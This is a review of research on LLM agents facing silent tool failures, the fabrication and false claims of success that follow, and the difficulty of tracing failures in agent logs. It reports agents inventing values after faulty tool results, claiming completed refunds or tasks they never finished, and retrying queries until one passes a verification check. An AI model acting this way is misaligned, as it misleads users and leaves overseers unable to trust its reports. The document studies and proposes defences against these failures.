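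Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A judge model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, assessed from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred.

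Agents treated 91.3% of the declared errors as a problem, but only 58.8% of the well-formed wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% is probably general suspicion. The wrong values raised the rate by only 32 points above that background. Some of the misses must also have been unavoidable, because an agent can't tell that a stock count of 14 should be 10 unless it has seen another figure to compare it with.

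The wrong values had little measurable effect on the final state of the environments. Runs with wrong values ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. Kraishan cautions that a wrong value the agent only reads will still change what it tells the user, which comparing final states doesn't capture.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) did grade what agents told the user, comparing each final answer with the known correct one. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault.

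Across 2,100 runs, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned incomplete data. When the tool denied permission, the agents usually said they couldn't get the data, and the rate was 15.3%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

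Kaynar and colleagues also found that the rate of fabrication depended on what the tool returned, even when the fault hit the same call in the same task. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models flagged problems 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same family. But Kraishan's judge looked only at what the agent wrote after the call, so a model that noticed a problem and didn't mention it would count as having missed it. That could explain part of the gap.

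### Answers that the tool never returned

*Fabrication after tool failure* means asserting a value that the tool's result can't support. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) isolated it in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and making sure the tool never supplied them. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

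Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if the model gives an unsupported value or makes up a reason for withholding one. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of these gave unsupported values. The rate was zero when the tool result carried an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate ranged from 3.5% for a result cut off before the value to 45.3% for one in which "REDACTED" replaced the value.

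The 45.3% needs careful interpretation because the definition of fabrication includes repeating the unusable content as if it were the answer, which counts the same as inventing a plausible figure. A customer who reads that her balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something is wrong, but she can't tell when the agent has invented a plausible balance.

Truncating data produced fabrication in 3.5% of responses in this study and 38.3% in the one by Kaynar and colleagues. The truncation in this study removed the only value the user had asked for, while in Kaynar and colleagues' study it usually left enough rows to compute a total, so the agent could produce a normal-looking answer without inventing anything.

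### Claims of success

An agent can also fail at a task and announce that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*. Advani analysed published runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do errands in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and the benchmark's tests check whether the apps are in the right state. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 runs that failed these tests and had a recorded status.

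This is a share of failures, not of all runs. It covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two write "success" whenever they finish, and it leaves out 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) are old. A run that made nine of ten required changes also counts as a failure, so these aren't all cases where nothing happened. But the best predictor of false success was that a run consisted mostly of read requests, meaning the agent looked things up and changed little or nothing before reporting success.

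Newer models do this too. Advani also examined 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent's closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund. The share of a model's failures that included such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

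Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failed airline and retail tasks, but in 3% of their failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but Advani tested only one domain with such a check and doesn't claim to have shown this.

Having another model read the transcript afterwards is an unreliable way to check whether a tool call worked. Advani tested five judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini. Given one false success from tau2-bench, where the agent claimed to have finished the task but hadn't, and one real success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. Giving them the full task specification didn't help.

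### Can a prompt fix it?

Two studies added an instruction to the prompt, and their results seem to conflict. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before its answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kraishan told Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of well-formed wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

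I think the difference in faults explains most of this.

In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the model can see the problem in the result because "REDACTED" is not a bank balance. It only needs an accepted alternative to answering. If the tool instead returns a balance that is 30% too high, the model can't recognize the error from the number alone. An instruction can change how a model responds to a failure it can see, but it can't supply the information the model needs to detect one.

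Two other studies support this explanation, because each tried much the same instruction on visible and invisible failures:

| Instruction | Failure visible to the model | Failure not visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Report missing data and never invent it** (Kaynar and colleagues) | permission denied: fabrication fell from 15% to 6% | incomplete data: 38% before, 40% after |
| **"Cannot be determined" is an allowed answer** (Dip and colleagues) | harness warns that the count failed a check: wrong answers fell from 70% to 18% | no warning: 74% before, 73% after |

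The wording of the instruction probably also matters. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure status to report, dishonesty fell only to 6.5%. Kraishan's instruction also lacked a failure status. Neither study tested an instruction that included one on a plausible but wrong value.

The two studies also measured different things. Kraishan counted false alarms, but the other study could not, because every tool result in it was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score there. False alarms can greatly reduce the number of correct answers. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run a consistency check themselves, wrong answers on faulty data fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but correct answers on data with no faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

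### Result envelopes

If models handle visible failures well, one remedy is to make more failures visible. A *result envelope* is a fixed set of fields that accompanies the value a tool returns. For the faulty stock check, it might look like this:

```
status:     partial
value:      14
requested:  coat, size L
applied:    coat
source:     stock server, live count
as_of:      10:09
```

The status field shows whether the value is usable. The `requested` and `applied` fields show what it covers, and a program can compare them without involving the model. Here the size is missing from `applied`, so the 14 covers every size. For a long list, the scope might read "records 1 to 1,000 of 10,000". For an empty result, it would distinguish "searched all orders and found none" from "searched only the archive".

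The evidence for the status field is fairly good, since there was no fabrication in Sethi and colleagues' main test when the tool declared its failure. They suggest converting silent failures into declared ones before the model sees them, but they haven't tested this. The case for a scope field is weaker. It would address the ignored filters and shortened lists found in real APIs, but only if the tool fills it in correctly, and a server that ignores the size by accident may still list it as applied.

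The harness can catch some of these mistakes without relying on the tool. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong, and the agents' answers were wrong 89.8% of the time. They then had the harness reject any request with a parameter that wasn't on the API's published list. Wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, probably in part because the rejection message listed the allowed names. The check didn't catch wrong values under correct names, so every answer was still wrong when a date was in the wrong format.

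### Withholding a suspect value

SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, tests counts by asking the same API related questions. Let F be the conditions in the request, C one of those conditions, and F′ the others. If N is the count that the API returns, a correct API must satisfy

N(F) + N(F′ and not C) = N(F′).

Suppose the shop has no coats in size L and 14 in other sizes. A working server returns 0 for size L, 14 for other sizes and 14 in total, so the first two counts add up to the total. A server that ignores the size returns 14 each time, so the first two counts add up to 28 instead of 14. The harness repeats the test for every condition in the request. If the count fails twice, the harness removes the number from the result and reports to the agent that the count couldn't be verified. It also rejects a final answer based on an unverified count.

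Dip and colleagues tested this with seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, on a catalogue of 400 invented records. The faults lasted for the whole run, so asking again didn't help. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, and accuracy on data without faults stayed at 84.9%. With three GPT-5.6 models, the share of wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

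SilentGuard's drawback is that the agent rarely answers when there is a fault. In 95.8% of the faulty runs it reported that it couldn't determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of calls were faulty, an unprotected agent would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. For the shop that is probably a good trade, because asking a colleague to check the shelf is less trouble than selling a coat that isn't there.

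Removing the number works much better than attaching a warning to it. With a warning alone, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, even though the models' stated confidence fell and many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the harness left the suspect number visible but accepted only verified counts, the GPT-5.6 models were still wrong 33.9% of the time. In that setup, about half of the open models' errors came from agents trying other queries until one passed the check.

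SilentGuard can't catch a fault that leaves the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finalising the system, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Many requests also have no sum to test. The returns agent's order lookup, for example, fetches a single record by its identifier, and only five of 16 documented operations of that type allowed any exact check.

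### Checks before a write

A write is a call that changes the outside system, such as a refund. It can also fail silently when the agent asks for something the rules forbid and the tool does it. If the shop's refund tool accepts any valid amount, it will pay out $240 even if the manager hasn't approved it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied tools of this sort in the airline tasks of tau2-bench. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. Their remedy is a *gate*, a small program that runs before a write:

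g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

At the shop, a gate would check the refund amount and the list of approvals, and reject any refund above $200 that had no approval. The agent would receive the reason for the rejection instead of a result, and could then request the manager's approval. The gate relies on the shop's records, so its decision doesn't depend on the customer's claims or the model's conclusions. In one airline task, the user gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16.

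Four gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated the test.

A gate can also block legitimate calls. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. The cancellation gate blocked 161, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Gates add little when the tool already enforces the rule, as the retail tools in the same benchmark do. After a rejection, the agent still has to work out how to finish the task. In one case, it kept running into the same gate and never found an allowed alternative.

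### Reading the system back

The harness can check whether a write took effect by querying the system it wrote to. After the refund call, it would retrieve all refunds on order 5512 from the payment system and check that there is exactly one, for $240. It would mark the refund as done and store the payment system's reference number as the receipt only after this check passed.

Many tools confirm only that they have accepted a request. At 10:14 the mail server confirmed that it had accepted the agent's message to the manager, but the manager may not have received it. A payment system may likewise accept a refund and process it an hour later. A read-back check therefore needs a third outcome, "pending", besides success and failure. Otherwise the harness might treat a slow refund as a failed one, and the agent might refund the customer twice.

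There is little direct evidence for read-back checks. Dip and colleagues list them among the checks that a correct API should pass, but didn't test them. The low rate of false success in Advani's telecom tasks offers some indirect support, and a read-back would expose an agent that claimed success without writing anything. The check works best when it uses a different route from the original call, since a faulty server can give the same wrong answer twice.

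A read-back also can't show whether the agent made the right request. If the agent misunderstood the customer and requested a refund for the whole order, the payment system will show that refund and the check will pass.

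## Why is it hard to find the step where a run went wrong?

The step that causes a failure can come long before anyone notices the failure, and logs often leave out the information that connects the two. Fuller logs make the step much easier to find in constructed tests but help less in real runs. Even with nearly complete logs, current methods miss the exact step in most long runs, partly because people disagree about which step is to blame.

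### Which step is to blame?

*Failure attribution* means finding the component and the step that caused a run to fail. A component can be one of several agents or a part of a single agent, such as its planner. Researchers call the step that caused the failure the *decisive step*, to distinguish it from the step where the failure became visible.

Suppose the returns agent takes "just refund it then" to mean the whole order and asks the manager to approve $335. The manager approves, and the shop refunds $95 too much. The overpayment happens at the refund call, but either the agent's misreading or the manager's approval could be the decisive step.

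Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, would choose the misreading. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, let the later ones adapt, and call the result τ_t. The mistake at t is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0.

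If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the first step after which every possible continuation fails. A mistake isn't decisive while a component responsible for catching it can still do so. The approval is the decisive step if the shop expects its manager to compare the amount with the customer's message, but the misreading is decisive if the manager only decides whether a large refund is acceptable. To find the decisive step, a reader therefore has to know who was responsible for checking what, and a list of calls and results may not include that.

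If annotators applied this definition literally, they would rarely pick an early step, because a model could in principle notice its own mistake at any later call. They have to judge which checks the system could rely on.

Different definitions of the failing step can pick out different steps in the same run. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the first failure from which the agent does not recover. Barke and colleagues re-examined a run that Zhang and colleagues had labelled, and found that the agents had recovered from the marked mistake by switching from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving an invented file path. Failed runs also tend to contain several mistakes. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents,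 and 68% of the runs had at least two failures.

### One log, two causes

A mistake has a *delayed effect* when every step between it and its first visible sign is valid. For example, one step may pick the wrong identifier, file name or version number, which a much later step then uses. If the wrong reference points to something that exists, the steps in between produce no error.

For example, the shop numbers the items in each order, and in order 5512 the coat is line 1 and the boots are line 2. While the agent waits for the manager, it saves a case note with the number of the line to refund. Once the approval arrives, it reads the note, looks up the line and issues the refund. In two separate runs, the shop refunds the boots instead of the coat:

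- In run A, the agent wrote 2 in the note when it should have written 1.
- In run B, the agent correctly wrote 1, but the notes store returned an old entry, 2, from an earlier question about the boots.

The harness logs the name, time and status of each call and, for refunds, the item and amount. Both runs leave the same log:

```
10:14  save case note      ok
11:02  approval received   ok
11:03  read case note      ok
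11:03  look up order line  ok
11:04  refund              boots, $95, ok
17:30  warehouse check     coat returned, boots refunded: FAILED
```

Every call before the warehouse check was valid. Line 2 exists, and the $95 refund is below the limit, so a gate on large refunds would not reject it. Reading the refund back from the payment system would have shown $95 for the boots, as the agent requested.

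After run A, an engineer should check how the model chose the line, and after run B, the notes store. Both runs leave the same text in the log, so the engineer can't tell from it which to check. A more careful engineer or a more capable model couldn't either, because any single diagnosis based on that text is wrong for one of the two runs.

The number the agent wrote and the number it later read would settle the question. If it wrote 1 and read 2, the store is at fault. If it wrote 2 and read 2, the fault lies with the agent or something it relied on. For instance, the order lookup might have listed the boots first. To rule that out, the engineer needs the input the model had when it wrote the note.

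### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether language models could do this work. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches and files. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and these runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One and had up to 130 steps.

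Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, the best result of any automatic method. The best result for naming the right step was 14.2%, when GPT-4o went through the log one step at a time. That is barely better than random guessing, which would have found the right step 11.6% of the time. All three figures are averages over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the original question. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero for every method.

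GPT-4o is an old model, and 14.2% is no longer a fair estimate of what models can do with these logs. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Sonnet 4, which found the right step in 38.8% of the short runs and 18.9% of the long ones when given a single direct prompt.

### What the agents had seen

The Who&When benchmark records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the benchmark's failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these logs. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, by placing a small program between each system and its language model to record every request and response.

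TraceElephant contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, contributed 85 failures, Magentic-One 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software, 44. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and measured how often a diagnosing agent built on GPT-4o still gave the right answer:

| Record available | Right component (%) | Right step (%) |
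|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 66 | 30 |
| **No metadata** | 57 | 23 |
| **No inputs** | 56 | 19 |
| **Neither, outputs only** | 54 | 17 |

The inputs are everything a component had received when it acted, including the messages visible to it. The metadata covers the task, each component's instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

The paper's abstract reports that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in step accuracy, which rises from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. Accuracy in identifying the component rises by 12 points. Step accuracy probably depends more on the inputs because outputs show only the order in which things happened, not whether a component ignored a fact or never received it.

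The labels themselves are uncertain. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round, before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The paper reports that the annotators divided the runs among themselves in that round, but not how many runs had more than one label. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they were unanimous. An automatic method that did as well as one of these experts working alone would still disagree with the final labels fairly often.

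TraceElephant also has some evidence of delayed effects in real runs. In Magentic-One runs, the diagnosing model found the faulty step 8% of the time when that step was in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake often shows only after later work has failed. Accuracy hardly varied with position in the other two systems, so the pattern may depend on how Magentic-One keeps exploring and revising its plan.

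### What standard telemetry leaves out

Companies often log agents with the tools they use for other software. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for generating, collecting and exporting data about running programs. It gives fields common names so that tools from different companies can read the same data. OpenInference builds on it with conventions for AI applications, covering model calls, retrieved context and tool use. A trace that follows either standard may still lack the values that explain a failure.

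Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested which parts of a trace are needed for diagnosis. They generated runs with planted mistakes, so they knew the cause of each failure. A faulty run proceeds like this:

1. The task is to update one record, such as an order. A registry in the trace lists valid references to the right record and to another one.
2. One of nine components, such as the planner or the memory, passes on the reference to the wrong record.
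3. Several ordinary steps follow.
4. A later step looks up the reference, and the system successfully updates the wrong record.
5. A final check compares the result with the task and fails.

Zhu and Pu gave 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones to five models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model saw the same runs with different parts of the record removed. The table gives the range across models. The detection score, F1, accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

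| Version of the trace | Detecting a failure (F1) | Finding the exact step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full record** | 99.3–100 | 33.8–97.2 |
| **Generic fields of either standard** | 99.5–100 | at most 0.5 |
| **Contents redacted** | 78.9–100 | at most 0.5 |
| **Only step types, statuses and links** | 82.7–100 | 0 |

With the generic fields, the models almost always detected that there was a mistake but almost never identified the step where it was made. About 99% of their answers instead named the step that updated the wrong record, which is where the mistake took effect.

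The second row is based on fields that Zhu and Pu chose, not on a measurement of what companies log. They kept the fields with a direct generic equivalent in the standards (names, tools, observations, statuses and links between steps) and used the same set for both. A company that also records which reference each component selected would be closer to the first row.

They then removed one kind of information at a time from the full record, using 144 of the faulty runs. Without the reference that each component had selected, no model found the faulty step in any run. Without the registry and other information on where references came from, accuracy ranged from 9% to 66% across the models. By contrast, four of the five models did at least as well without the tool inputs and state changes as with the full record. Qwen 3.7 Max improved from 40.3% to at least 81.2%, apparently because the record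 contained less distracting material about later steps.

Several of these results follow from how Zhu and Pu built the test:

- **Near-perfect detection.** Every faulty run ends with a failed check that the models can see. A silent failure has no such check, so real detection rates could be much lower.
- **The fall to zero.** Each faulty run has a twin with a different cause, and the two traces become identical once the selected references are gone. No reader could have scored above 50% on average. That the models scored zero, not something closer to 50%, is a finding about the models, which nearly always chose the later step at which the reference took effect.
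- **High accuracy with full records.** There is essentially one kind of mistake, and the trace contains the task, the registry and the wrong reference. A careful reader can look for the first reference that doesn't match the task.

A smaller test with a second kind of planted mistake gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 92% of 25 faulty runs when it had the full record, and in none when the record left out the decision that caused the failure.

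Real failures were much harder to locate. On 218 of the TraceElephant runs, the same five models found the labelled step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time with the full view, and never with the contents redacted. However, even in the full view, Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of any request longer than 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

They also tested models on cases like runs A and B, where the same trace fits two different causes. They told the models to report insufficient evidence if the trace didn't support a single origin. When the trace contained little information, none of the models named a step. When it was detailed but still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 named one anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and the other two in every case.

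A stricter prompt, which required the model to rule out other origins before answering, reduced these rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% for the first three models. It had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the trace did contain the answer, from 24.3% of those cases to 34.0%.

### Imposing structure on a trace

If a trace contains the necessary information but a model can't find it, reorganising the trace may help. Three systems do this in different ways.

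Barke and colleagues built AgentRx, a system that turns expectations about a run into checks. Each check has a condition for when it applies and a statement that should then be true. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a check that recounted the options in the tool's result and found the agent's number was wrong. A program makes such comparisons when the values are in structured fields, and a model handles the rest. A judge model then reads the run with a list of failed checks and the evidence for each.

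FALAT, by Rafi and colleagues, tries to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that inherited it. It first works out how the task should proceed, without looking at the intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning doesn't influence the result. It then summarises the run at several levels of detail, selects suspicious steps, and labels the links between them. For example, a later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, introduce a new error, or have no connection with it. In run A, with the note's contents on record, the refund builds on the note, so FALAT should trace the error to the step that wrote the note.

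*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a system that turns a run into a graph. Each step has fields for its purpose, reasoning, action and result, and the links show which steps depend on which. AgentScope checks the graph for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating a step or choosing a tool that contradicts the stated reasoning. It keeps every candidate failure until the end, then selects the one that best explains the outcome.

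The results vary by test set:

| System and test set | Failed runs | Strongest comparison (%) | With structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentRx**, retail customer service | 39 | 31.6 | 42.7 |
| **AgentRx**, Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| **AgentRx**, cloud incidents | 42 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| **FALAT**, Who&When, short runs | 126 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| **FALAT**, Who&When, long runs | 58 | 20.7 | 29.1 |
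| **AgentScope**, its own planted faults | 303 | 3.6 | 31.4 |
| **AgentScope**, Who&When, long runs | 58 | 24.1 | 22.4 |

The comparison for AgentRx is GPT-5 reading the same runs with the better of two prompts, but without the added checks or a checklist of failure types. In the AgentScope rows, GPT-5.1 did not see the correct answers to the tasks. The comparisons for FALAT are the highest scores that Rafi and colleagues list for other methods, some of which use different models.

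Structure seems to help, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain on retail tasks is about four more correct answers out of 39, and FALAT's gain on long runs is about five out of 58. The table also shows the best AgentRx setting for each test set, which favours the system. On cloud incidents, the best setting used the checklist but none of the failed checks.

AgentScope has a large advantage on its own dataset because Bi and colleagues planted the same ten kinds of failure that the system looks for. On the long Who&When runs, where people labelled failures that had occurred naturally, AgentScope did slightly worse than the same model reading the log step by step.

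Bi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the labels. The labels in Who&When generally mark the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the mistake with the greatest effect on the outcome. They reviewed AgentScope's selections and found that many were later steps in the same chain of errors, such as the step where an agent submitted its answer.

Checks can also draw attention to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. AgentRx focused on step 51, where a safety filter blocked a request, because the failed checks pointed there. In the shop, a check that the refunded item matches the approved item would fail at 11:04 in both run A and run B, and the engineer would still have to trace the wrong number back to its source.

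### Changing one step and running it again

Reading a trace can only suggest a cause. *Counterfactual replay* tests that suggestion by repeating the run with one thing changed. An engineer could use it to distinguish runs A and B, even though their logs are the same. If the engineer forces the agent to write 1 in the note in each replay, run A will refund the coat. Run B will still refund the boots, because the store still returns the old entry. However, the replay has to start with the notes store as it was that morning and use a test copy of the payment system, so that it doesn't pay the customer again.

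Chen and colleagues tested an automatic version on TraceElephant. The diagnosing agent reads the trace and proposes up to three candidate steps, each with a reason and a description of what should have happened. The system replays the run up to a candidate and changes the model's input at that step to try to prevent the mistake. It then checks whether the expected behaviour appears over the next three steps and the original problem does not recur.

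This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven of the 220 failures. The paper describes this gain as 10%, which is again relative. Component accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. Without the correct answer or test result for the task, step accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%.

The gain is probably so small for several reasons. Replay can only confirm or reject steps that the agent picked out by reading the trace, so it doesn't help when the agent missed the right one. A window of three steps is also too short to show many delayed effects. Chen and colleagues chose it because longer windows let in more random variation, and because many runs would have failed later for other reasons even after a correction. And if a model behaves correctly once its input steers it away from a mistake, that shows the step could have gone better, but not that the step caused the failure.

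FALAT also uses a model to judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run, without rerunning anything. This takes less compute and avoids having to restore outside systems, but the judgement can be wrong in the same ways as any other reading of the trace.

### How much of the difficulty is missing state?

Missing state can be the only reason the faulty step is hard to find. No one can diagnose runs A and B from the log they share, but recording two numbers would be enough to tell them apart. In TelemetrySuffBench, the best models almost never found the right step at first, but they found it 97% of the time once the trace included the relevant decisions and references.

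In real runs, missing records seem to explain a smaller part of the difficulty. In TraceElephant, the diagnosing model, GPT-4o, chose the wrong step in 83% of failures when it was given only outputs, and in 70% when it was also given the inputs and metadata. The fuller records therefore removed about a sixth of the errors. Better records could probably help more than this, since GPT-4o may have missed evidence that a current model would use. Zhu and Pu's newer models did no better on these runs, but they were given shortened inputs, so their results don't settle whether a current model would benefit more from full records.

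The step where a run went wrong can be hard to find even when there is only one agent and the record is detailed. The retail runs in the AgentRx benchmark involve a single agent, and the record includes its messages, tool calls and results, along with the shop's policy and descriptions of the tools. GPT-5 still found the right step at most 31.6% of the time without help, and 42.7% with generated checks.

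Much of the remaining difficulty appears to come from the length of the runs. The retail runs had a median of 36 steps. The cloud incidents had a median of three steps, though each step was longer, and the same model was right 80.2% of the time on them without any help. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a lucky guess is more likely when there are fewer steps. But Qwen improved after Zhu and Pu removed part of the trace, which suggests that the amount of material also matters.

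Newer models and methods have raised step accuracy on Who&When well above the original 14.2%, even though its logs have never included the agents' full inputs. Much of the early difficulty was therefore in using the evidence the logs did contain.

Some errors would remain even with a perfect reader, because annotators disagree about which step was decisive and benchmarks define it differently. Rafi and colleagues also point out that a failure can result from a combination of mistakes, in which case no single correction would have saved the run. More logging won't resolve these cases. Writing down who is responsible for each check would help with some of them, because it would show whether the manager or the agent should have caught the $335.

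None of these studies compares agents that keep explicit state with agents that rely on a transcript. A full TraceElephant record is mostly a very complete transcript, and its reader must still infer which facts mattered and where they came from. TelemetrySuffBench comes closer to explicit state because it stores each selected reference in its own field, but its runs are artificial. Zhu and Pu plan to test whether recording these links explicitly improves diagnosis on traces from working systems.

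Until diagnosis of single runs improves, engineers can get more reliable results by combining diagnoses from many runs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault across the Magentic-One runs, despite many errors on individual cases. This can help a team decide which component to work on first, but it won't explain why a particular customer was refunded for the wrong item.

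## How can an agent's state be recorded explicitly?

Engineers record an agent's state in five main forms: notes that the agent keeps, a typed object that the harness updates, a position in a state machine, an event log, and records on a tool server. A program can check very little about free-form notes and much more about an event log. Storing an event log added little overhead in the one system where researchers measured it. There is less evidence that any of these forms makes agents succeed more often.

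| Form | Who writes it | What a program can check | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notes file** | the model | that the file exists and when it changed | measured gains on reading tasks, for notes combined with search and training |
| **Typed object** | the harness | that each field holds an allowed kind of value | design argument |
| **State machine** | the harness, by rule or at the model's request | that the current state permits the next step | measured gains with 2023 models, mixed results since |
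| **Event log** | the harness | that the stored state matches the history | cost measured, benefits argued |
| **Tool server** | the server | that an identifier exists and the caller may use it | design argument and developers' experience |

### Notes that the agent keeps

The simplest record is a text file that the agent writes and rereads. At 10:15 the returns agent's file might contain this:

```
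Order 5512. Coat too small, next size up is out of stock,
customer fine with a refund. Asked manager, waiting to hear.
```

A person can understand this quickly. A program can check when the agent last changed the file, but it can't reliably infer from "waiting to hear" that a refund is forbidden for now.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained models to work from notes like these. Their models, called StateLM, read one piece of a long document at a time, write the useful facts in a notebook, and delete the raw text from their own context. An ordinary agent's history only grows, but StateLM computes its next state as

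s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, o_t),

where a_t is the latest action, o_t is its result, and F can remove earlier items. This has the same shape as the update rule φ that Chittepu and colleagues searched for, but here the model decides what to drop, and there a fixed program did.

To teach this, Liu and colleagues collected 3,300 runs by Claude Opus 4.1 and discarded those that reached a wrong answer or didn't delete text promptly. They trained smaller models on the rest, then refined them with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on questions about long documents rose by 5% to 12%, while the models used a quarter of the active context. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, StateLM scored up to 52%, compared with about 5% for the ordinary versions of the models.

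This result can't be credited to the notes alone, because StateLM also had a search tool and special training. The tasks also suit note-taking unusually well, because the model is given the question before it starts reading and can select its notes accordingly. The returns agent, however, has to keep notes for questions nobody has asked yet, such as a manager's query next week.

A model's notes can also be wrong. In StateLM's reinforcement learning, a run scored +1 for a correct final answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an unfinished or badly formatted one. The reward didn't check notes against their source passages, so a wrong note lowered the score only if it led to a bad answer. The model can load the passage again, but it has little reason to once it has the note.

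### Typed objects

A typed object is a set of named fields, each with a declared kind of value. In the returns record, `amount` would have to be a sum of money and `status` one of a short list of values, such as "awaiting approval" or "refunded". The harness fills in these fields from tool results, so the model can't change `status` to "refunded" just by saying that the refund is done.

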